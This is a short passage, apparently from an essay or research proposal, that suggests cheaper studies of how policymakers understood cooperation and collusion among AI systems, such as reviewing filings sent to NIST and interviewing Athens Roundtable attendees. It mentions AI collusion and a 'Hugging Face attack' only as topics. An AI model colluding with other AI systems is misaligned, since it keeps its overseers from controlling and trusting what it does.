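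Cheaper studies could come before the experiment. Researchers could read every filing that NIST received and record what each submitter wrote about joint behaviour, good or bad. They could also interview the policymakers and diplomats who attended the Foundation's private discussions at the Athens Roundtable about what they remember hearing on cooperation and collusion. Those memories would be useful, but the Hugging Face attack may have influenced them. The experiment would have the same problem, because many participating officials would already have read about swarms.
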